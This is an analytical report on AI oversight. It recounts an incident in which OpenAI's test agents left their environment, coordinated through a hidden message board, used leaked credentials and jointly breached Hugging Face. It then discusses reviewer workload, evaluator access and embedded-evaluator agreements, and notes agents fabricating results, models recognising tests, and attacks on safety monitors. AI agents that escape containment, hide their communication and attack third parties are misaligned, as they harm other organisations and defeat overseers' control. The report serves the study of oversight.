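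The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. An internal team had seen the message board in late May, and responders saw it again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. The company already had this information when testing resumed, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight. A shared ledger that listed the message board as an open issue, with an owner and a severity rating, might have informed the leaders, provided they had to read it before testing could resume.

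The July repairs also show why the wording of a finding matters. Responders took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they had found and rebuilt the service. That resolved the finding if it was "this flaw gives agents administrator access", but if it was "agents can communicate and reach the internet when they should not", the repair lasted less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearing of the message board as a side effect of the rebuild, which suggests that nobody had set out to fix the wider problem.

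OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), written by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the details strongly suggest the hack was "foreseeable and avoidable".

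The evidence that the July attack was avoidable is stronger than the evidence that it was foreseeable. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation in June and not restarted it until it understood the message board, the attack would probably not have happened in the way it did. Someone in June could have foreseen more unauthorised access, but it would have been much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would jointly attack another company. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents in an unrelated experiment had used leaked Hugging Face credentials in May. This makes the target less surprising now, but there is no sign that the June responders knew about it.

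### What OpenAI repaired afterwards

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack. By then it had blocked ExploitGym and cut off most of the research environment's internet access. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of models responsible. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still in use. The gap was small and OpenAI reported it openly, but the company had wrongly counted the shutdown as complete for six days.

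OpenAI's longer plan covers security, monitoring, incident response, and training models to behave safely. The company describes many of the steps as still in progress, even under the heading "Changes made".

| Corrective step | Status in late August | Outside check that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaws in the shared service's software | OpenAI reported them to the developer, JFrog | JFrog worked with OpenAI to test the patches |
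| Isolate high-risk tests more strongly | Some requirements in force, other work continuing | None specific to this step |
| Monitor models' written reasoning during training and testing | Expanding, with the aim of covering every model connected to tools | None specific to this step |
| Build a tool to stop evaluations across the company | In development | None specific to this step |
| Decide which warnings must go to whom, and who may halt work | In development | None specific to this step |

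The plan gives no completion dates or individual owners, so an outsider cannot tell when a step is overdue. That may be understandable five weeks after the company discovered the breach, and OpenAI may have dates and owners in its internal records, which an assessor could request.

One of the new requirements addresses the mistake of 27 June. OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof that investigators found in the Columbia disaster, where it had fallen on the engineers who were worried. To check that the rule works, an assessor could ask how many alerts passed the 30-minute limit and how many of those led to a pause.

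OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so detecting the same incident is a fairly easy test. A better test would use breach attempts that the monitor's builders had never seen.

METR and Redwood cannot verify these repairs for outsiders because their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remediation. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings and identify improvements, but that does not confirm that the improvements work. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee were among those reviewing the remediation, though the committee's part in the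 earlier decisions remains undisclosed.

OpenAI also delayed some of its most advanced training. According to Not For Private Gain, it announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and update its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The framework had promised a further update before any model reached "critical" capability. The critics point out that OpenAI then classified its new model, Astra, as critical in cybersecurity without having published that update. OpenAI had described extra protections for Astra, so the missing update doesn't mean that the model had none. But the update would count as overdue in a ledger, because a model had already reached the critical level.

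A repair can also hold at one company while the same kind of failure appears at another. METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from testing, fabricated results and actions against users' wishes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To follow up on the Hugging Face findings, an outside team could run new agents in the rebuilt test environment and check whether the agents can still reach each other or the internet.

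## Review time and staff relative to the system's complexity

Checking a repair takes reviewers' time, as does the rest of an oversight body's work. Even a board with a firm veto and outspoken members will approve things it has not understood if it has 10 hours to do 40 hours of work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior loses real authority in the same way.

Review load is the amount of material and the complexity of the system relative to the qualified reviewer time available. If the work can be expressed in hours, the load is those hours divided by the reviewer hours available, so a board with 40 hours of work and 10 hours to do it has a load of 4. If the load is above 1, the reviewers must have skipped, skimmed, sampled or delegated part of the work, and an assessor can ask which part.

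### Hours per item examined

A new capability or a changed safeguard has no obvious reading time, so it is easier to calculate how many qualified reviewer-hours the body had for each item it needed to examine. The assessor can count as items new capabilities, the kinds of action the system can take without a person's approval (a rough measure of autonomy), test reports, and changes to the system since the last review.

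Suppose a company announces that its safety board had 15 working days to review its latest model, up from 10 for the previous one.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Working days | 10 | 15 |
| Qualified reviewers | 6, full time | 4, half time |
| Reviewer-hours (8-hour days) | 480 | 240 |
| New capabilities | 3 | 6 |
| Actions allowed without approval | 4 | 10 |
| Test reports | 20 | 40 |
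| Changes since the last review | 3 | 4 |
| Items in total | 30 | 60 |
| Hours per item | 16 | 4 |

The review lasted 50% longer, but the time for each item fell by 75%. This drop isn't visible in the number of calendar days, because that number leaves out how many people worked on the review, how much of their week they spent on it, and how much they had to examine.

Adding the number of test reports to the number of new capabilities is crude, since a capability may take far longer to assess than a report. The weights hardly matter in this example, because available hours fell by 62.5% per change, 75% per capability and per report, and 80% per permitted action, so any weighting gives a fall between 62.5% and 80%. If the four figures had moved in different directions, the assessor would have to report them separately.

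The ratio is most useful for comparing successive models at one company. One company may divide the same tests into 20 reports and another into 200, but a single company's reporting habits vary less from one model to the next. The assessor should decide who counts as qualified before adding up the hours. A reasonable rule is to include only people who could have run or criticised the tests, and to count only the time they spent on the review.

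### Reading 70,000 messages

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how large the review load can become. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks. METR had three investigators at OpenAI for a total of six days. If each had read for ten hours a day, they would have had 180 hours, enough for about 15% of this material. Their review load for this material alone, meaning the hours needed divided by the hours available, was therefore about 6.5.

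One minute is probably too little, because METR found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. The team also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if every transcript had been only a million tokens long, one person would have needed about 31 working years to read them all.

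Reviewers can respond by reading a sample. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check what the set left out, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and found 15 about the attack, but they could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six, and it estimated from a larger sample that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and METR used the same kind of test to judge that the agents in it accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

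A small random sample exposed that gap, but such a sample can easily miss rare messages, just as it can miss one or two bad repairs. If 70 of the 70,000 messages were crucial, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewers would have to read about 3,000 messages, which would take about 50 hours.

Sampling costs reviewers little independence if they choose the records themselves, but OpenAI chose the first set.

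The investigators also had AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was one of the two known to be involved in the incident. METR describes these reading agents as often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct look better than it was. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, though they found no case of it.

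OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could read. It gave them free use of the model, which they estimated was worth about $400,000, and raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. This was generous, but an overseer loses some independence when the party it oversees limits how fast it can read.

METR says an investigation of this kind would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Other reviewers in that position could use a model from a different developer, if the company's confidentiality terms allow it. They could also test the AI reader by planting known problems in the material. If it finds 12 of 20 planted problems, they should assume it is missing a good share of the real ones too.

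Extra time improved the investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and the investigators received the full set of messages late on the second day. Their first draft said that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they substantially expanded and revised the report each time. They learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

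### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Some of the best evidence that time pressure affects safety decisions comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and it aims to decide on applications by set deadlines. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, based on what happened once patients were taking them.

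| Later problem | Odds ratio in the original article | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply that about 10% of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn, which is slightly less than 5.5 times the rate. The confidence interval would allow anything from 2.6% to 36%.

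The interval is wide because the FDA withdraws few drugs, so reclassifying two or three could change the result considerably. FDA officials challenged the accuracy of the data in a letter to the journal, and the researchers corrected it. The table shows the figures published before the correction, so an assessor should not quote them as the settled size of the effect. In 2012, Carpenter and other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

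Something other than haste could explain the result. The FDA may approve easy applications early and be left with difficult drugs near the deadline, and those drugs might cause more problems however long the FDA spent on them. The study also measures when the FDA decided, not how many hours its reviewers worked. It gives an assessor good reason to look closely at approvals made just before a launch date, but no way to calculate how much danger is added by losing a week of review.

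At an AI company, the assessor could record how many days before the planned launch the body approved each model, then check whether serious problems emerged more often after last-minute approvals. With only a few releases a year, it would take a long time to see a pattern.

### An attempt to make auditors publish their workload

Financial auditors face the same question of whether the people who signed an approval had time to do the work. In November 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, adopted rules that would have made audit firms publish standard figures, including the workload of partners and managers, senior people's share of the hours, and how the hours were split before and after the client's financial year ended.

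Investor advocates had long wanted such figures to help shareholders decide whether to ratify a company's choice of auditor, according to Thomson Reuters. The rules needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had until 11 March 2025 to act on the metrics. The board withdrew them on 11 February, according to an SEC notice.

*PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics* (Bramwell, 2025) called the withdrawal a victory for the rules' opponents, who included many of the largest accounting firms. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, had argued that the requirements would harm investors and capital markets, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics*. So even in a long-established profession, outsiders could not count on comparable figures about reviewers' time.

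The defeated rules are still a useful model for a request to an AI company. The assessor could ask how many people reviewed each release, how many hours they worked and how many of those hours came from senior specialists. The assessor could also ask how the hours were split before and after the day the company fixed its launch date, rather than the end of a financial year, because reviewers who do most of their work after that day are under more pressure to approve.

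### Testing windows for AI models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to assess its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, and that people involved described the newer testing as less thorough and short of resources. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

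One of the newspaper's sources said testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the work, according to Windows Central. A test lasting a few days might well have missed them. But GPT-4's testers were inventing many of their methods as they went, and a team that already knows what to look for can find the same capabilities faster.

Later records do not show review time falling steadily from months to days. The testing windows in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research for it, and a person spot-checked it. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

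| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
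| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models roughly tripled between February and August 2025, then fell by a third. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models was short throughout and shortest for the newest one. These are only the cases with published figures, so they may not be typical. People also use the word "window" loosely, since OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for the same work on o3.

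The European Union's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks. Three business days is 15% of that. GPT-5 came closest, with METR first getting access 20 business days before release, but METR spent three weeks on the evaluation.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that with more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix tests that do not work, and run them again. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability or to report one that the model does not have. But the developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators for longer and may have to delay the release.

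Evaluators' accounts of what they could not do are often more informative than the number of days they had. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second version two days later. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Its refusal shows that it had too little time for that work. A hurried report would have made the system card look stronger by adding another outside evaluation.

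A review period can also end before the version to be tested is ready. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute examined GPT-5.5's safeguards but could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. Time spent on an earlier version is still useful, especially for measuring what a model can do, but safeguards may change in the last few days before release. The assessor should therefore separately count the hours reviewers had with the released version.

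OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that, at the US government's request, the company began the release of its next family of models with a limited preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI said that its safeguard testing had been "more intensive than for any earlier release" and would continue during the preview (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-5.6*). A staged release gives reviewers more time while few people can use the model, but this adds to their authority only if they can still delay general release. The claim that testing was "more intensive" is also hard to check without a figure for hours or staff.

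Newer models may also need more hours for the same test. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when tested, a reassuring score may not mean it lacks the ability, and reviewers need time to find out. Outside evaluators also disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. To decide between them, a reader would want to know how many hours each had and how their tests differed.

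Nearly all the published figures give only the number of days or weeks a review lasted. GPT-5's system card also gives a headcount for Microsoft's red team (specialists who try to make a system fail), which had more than 70 experts and spent several weeks on the model. Nobody can calculate the total hours without knowing how much of that time each expert spent on the work. As miclchen points out, Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest investor, so the best-staffed review in the compilation was not independent.

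### Why fewer hours can be enough

A long review may involve little work, because a proposal can wait in a queue for five weeks before a reviewer reads it in an afternoon. Logs that show when reviewers opened files and ran tests are better evidence of how much time they spent than the dates on which the review began and ended.

A specialist who has tested ten earlier models may find a problem in an hour that a newcomer would miss in a week, and good software can run tests overnight that once took a team a month. OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times could therefore be right. If it is, the company should be able to show that its faster tests find as much as the slower ones did, for example by running both on the same model. A release that changes little also needs less work, and Charnock and colleagues accept that basic access may be enough for a minor update.

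Counting review hours can do harm if it leads a company to inflate them by adding junior staff, scheduling long meetings or including time spent waiting for files. Assessors can partly guard against this by planting errors for reviewers to find. Suppose an assessor hides ten faults in a set of test results. An experienced reviewer finds eight in five hours, and a team of newcomers finds four in 40 hours. The assessor should give more weight to the experienced reviewer's approval, even though the newcomers spent eight times as many hours.

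Low hours are most worrying when even highly skilled reviewers could not have covered the material in that time. An expert who read agents' messages three times as fast as the one-minute estimate would still need about 390 hours to read 70,000 of them. If two such experts approved a system after a week, they could have read at most about a fifth of the messages, and the assessor should ask how they chose which ones to read.

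## Access to raw information

Reviewers can study only what they can see, however much time they have. Raw information about a model includes logs, test outputs, staff testimony and checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that a company will prefer to offer summaries instead. The company can then answer every question truthfully and still reveal little if the overseer doesn't know what else to ask.

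### A ladder of access

| Kind of access | What the overseer can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings by management | Question a summary | Whatever management left out, and errors in the underlying data |
| Documents on request | Read originals | Documents the overseer has never heard of |
| Choice of sample | Pick records at random from a set | Records the company deleted or kept out of the set |
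| Direct queries of logs and models | Follow up a suspicion without asking for each record | Anything the company did not log |
| Unaccompanied staff interviews | Learn what worried people and where to look | What staff do not know or are afraid to mention |
| Standing access to internal tools | Watch work as it happens | Excluded categories, and decisions people made aloud |

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not publish, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. Someone who sees only a summary of the survey results can check whether the conclusion follows from them, but can't tell whether the questions were sensible.

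Original documents are better evidence than answers prepared for an overseer, especially if their writers did not expect an overseer to read them. For a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2025) received existing internal material, written answers to its questions, and spoken answers from key employees. Anthropic could shape the answers to suit the review, but it could shape the existing material only by choosing which documents to share or altering them. An assessor can ask how much of the evidence predates the overseer's first request.

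When the overseer chooses the sample, the company has less influence over which records the overseer reads. The random check exposed the gaps in OpenAI's first selection of Hugging Face transcripts because the investigators had the full set of messages. A random sample from a set the company had already filtered would have looked just as rigorous but might have revealed nothing.

An oversight body that queries a company's logs and models directly may reveal its suspicions to the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers each need privacy from the other, and considers cryptographic and hardware ways to protect both. A developer that can read an evaluator's test questions could train its next model on them, or work out what the evaluator has noticed and prepare an explanation.

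Interviews are most useful for finding out what to request. If an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was off for a week in March, the overseer knows which logs to read. But the engineer might not mention it with a manager in the room. Standing access to the logs is better because the overseer can find the gap without a tip or a request.

An overseer can have one of these kinds of access without the others. An outside evaluator might query a model freely for weeks and never meet the people who trained it. The assessor should therefore record each kind separately, with its start and end dates and the systems it covered.

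### Why testing the model from outside falls short

Most outside evaluations of AI models have used black-box access, in which the evaluator sends the model questions and sees only its answers. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this with two other kinds of access and argues that it is too little for a rigorous audit.

White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set during training). The auditor can then search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, study what happens inside it as it produces an answer, or train it further to see whether a dangerous ability is only suppressed. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. This helps the auditor decide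 what to test and judge how carefully the company worked.

A black-box test can still prove that a problem exists, because one harmful answer is enough. It is much weaker evidence that no problem exists, which is what a company usually needs to show to release a model. The paper accepts that deeper access brings security risks and discusses technical, physical and legal ways to reduce them. It also concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

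The timing of access also matters. Evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alert. Evaluators cannot learn these things by questioning the model.

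In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, the testers found several new vulnerabilities in both exercises. A vulnerability in a monitor may never show up in the model's answers, so an evaluator who could see only those answers would probably have missed them.

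### The September pledges

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September 2026 that AI companies admit such evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's position in some of the talks had changed by 8 October.

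The companies partly disputed this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. Anthropic kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and redacted only confidential information. But redaction can remove a report's main evidence even if nobody has the right to reject the report.

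The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. Reuters reports that they feared evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and considered having employees watch the evaluators at work. METR, an evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. But a detail of how a company trains its models can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging whether the models are safe.

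### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model).

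Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

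Reuters reports that METR cannot see customer data, privileged information or architecture, while UA.News reports that Anthropic can remove them from METR's reports. The difference matters because an evaluator who has read a secret can use it to reach a conclusion without publishing it, so an assessor should check the contract to see which account is correct. Architecture matters most of the three because a model's design can affect whether people can follow its reasoning, one of the concerns the dismissed OpenAI researchers said they had raised.

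Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. If Anthropic says that "independent evaluators" have examined a model, the assessor should ask which tier they were in.

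Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. METR has similar daily access but lacks a bank regulator's authority. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator, and METR has no legal power to stay if Anthropic changes its mind.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (which develops tools for studying how models work internally).

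Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.

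Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will study how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. They will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They will also see safety documentation, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs.

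METR's agreement with OpenAI is more limited than its agreement with Anthropic. OpenAI's terms, as thezvi quotes them, limit the first phase to misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to a further study of OpenAI's monitors but haven't agreed on its scope.

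Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make the models safer, but an assessor should count it as technical help unless Goodfire also reports on OpenAI's decisions.

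| Arrangement | Length | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | No end date reported | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after redaction |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | One report, after redaction, with nothing on unreleased models |
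| OpenAI and METR | Not reported | Not on OpenAI's list of what METR receives | After redaction |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not reported | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Findings as the work progresses |

Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish anything based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the monitor's logs, before publishing the claim. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony that embarrasses it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits the conclusions.

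OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect what they can judge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Those grounds could cover a lot of what an evaluator of model training would want to see.

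The restriction on unreleased models may matter more to outsiders. Oversight bodies seem to have the least reach over internal use, and Transluce's public report will include nothing about the internal model it tests. The complete version will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, where Transluce can also take disputes over access. If Transluce finds something alarming in that model, the public will depend on the committee to act.

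Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are normal for people entering a sensitive workplace, but a company could also use them to keep out its toughest critics, so an assessor should ask whether OpenAI rejected anyone, and why.

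### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This largely settles whether OpenAI has met Altman's pledge so far, since Transluce is a party to the agreement and has no obvious reason to understate its access.

Critics objected to three of the terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the four assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These details come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

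The missing Slack access matters because an evaluator who could read several teams' messages before the Hugging Face attack might have told OpenAI's leaders about the agents' message board, which one team had already seen. Company messages contain private remarks and unrelated trade secrets, so a company could reasonably give evaluators access only to channels about safety, training and incidents. It is unclear from the reports whether METR can read Anthropic's internal messages, so an assessor should ask.

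As thezvi points out, none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap is harder to justify. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and its October proposal called for the same kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

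OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for judging safety claims.

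The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with short pilots. It explains the limits on access less well, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier under the same conditions. There is also at least a standard for reporting the terms, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its conditions.

Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. thezvi thinks the agreements fall short of the pledge but welcomes them, because OpenAI chose credible groups and nobody had forced it to admit them. This seems right for now. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. If it goes ahead on those terms, it will be some evidence for OpenAI's claim that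 access will deepen.

### Redacted and missing evidence

METR's publication terms are much better than they were for its first evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was confidential, with no right to disclose its findings and no formal expectation that the work would affect a release. METR said nobody should regard it as having audited those models.

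By March 2026, METR had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and had judged the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore rely on a reviewer who has seen the missing text, though they still have to trust METR's judgement.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studies the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers learn more from this statement than they would from a count of redacted lines.

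A company can also keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything, so counting redactions does not show how much was withheld. METR's review of Anthropic's February report found no redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, although the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

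### Full access without the skills to use it

Intelligence services guard their records at least as closely as AI companies do. Yet every EU member state gives at least one oversight body full access to intelligence records, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The agency also found that a lack of technical expertise is still one of the main obstacles to oversight.

Outside AI evaluators often have the expertise to interpret raw records but have to negotiate for them, while intelligence overseers have a legal right to records that they may struggle to interpret. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, either problem makes the overseer less likely to be informed. The European finding shows that a state can open very sensitive records to outsiders, which weakens the argument that secrecy makes it impossible for AI companies to give full access. However, intelligence overseers usually work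 under strict secrecy laws and do not go on to work for a rival service.

A board of eminent people can still lack direct access to information. If an AI company gives its safety board every log but no member can write a database query, the board has to ask a company employee to run its searches, which is in effect the same as requesting documents. An assessor can ask who ran the board's last search and whether that person works for the company.

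### Measuring access

An assessor can start with the share of requests that the company met in full, but should also group the requests by kind of access. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 requests and the company fully meets 15 of them, or 75%. The other five may have been the only requests for raw logs, in which case the company fully met none of the requests of that kind.

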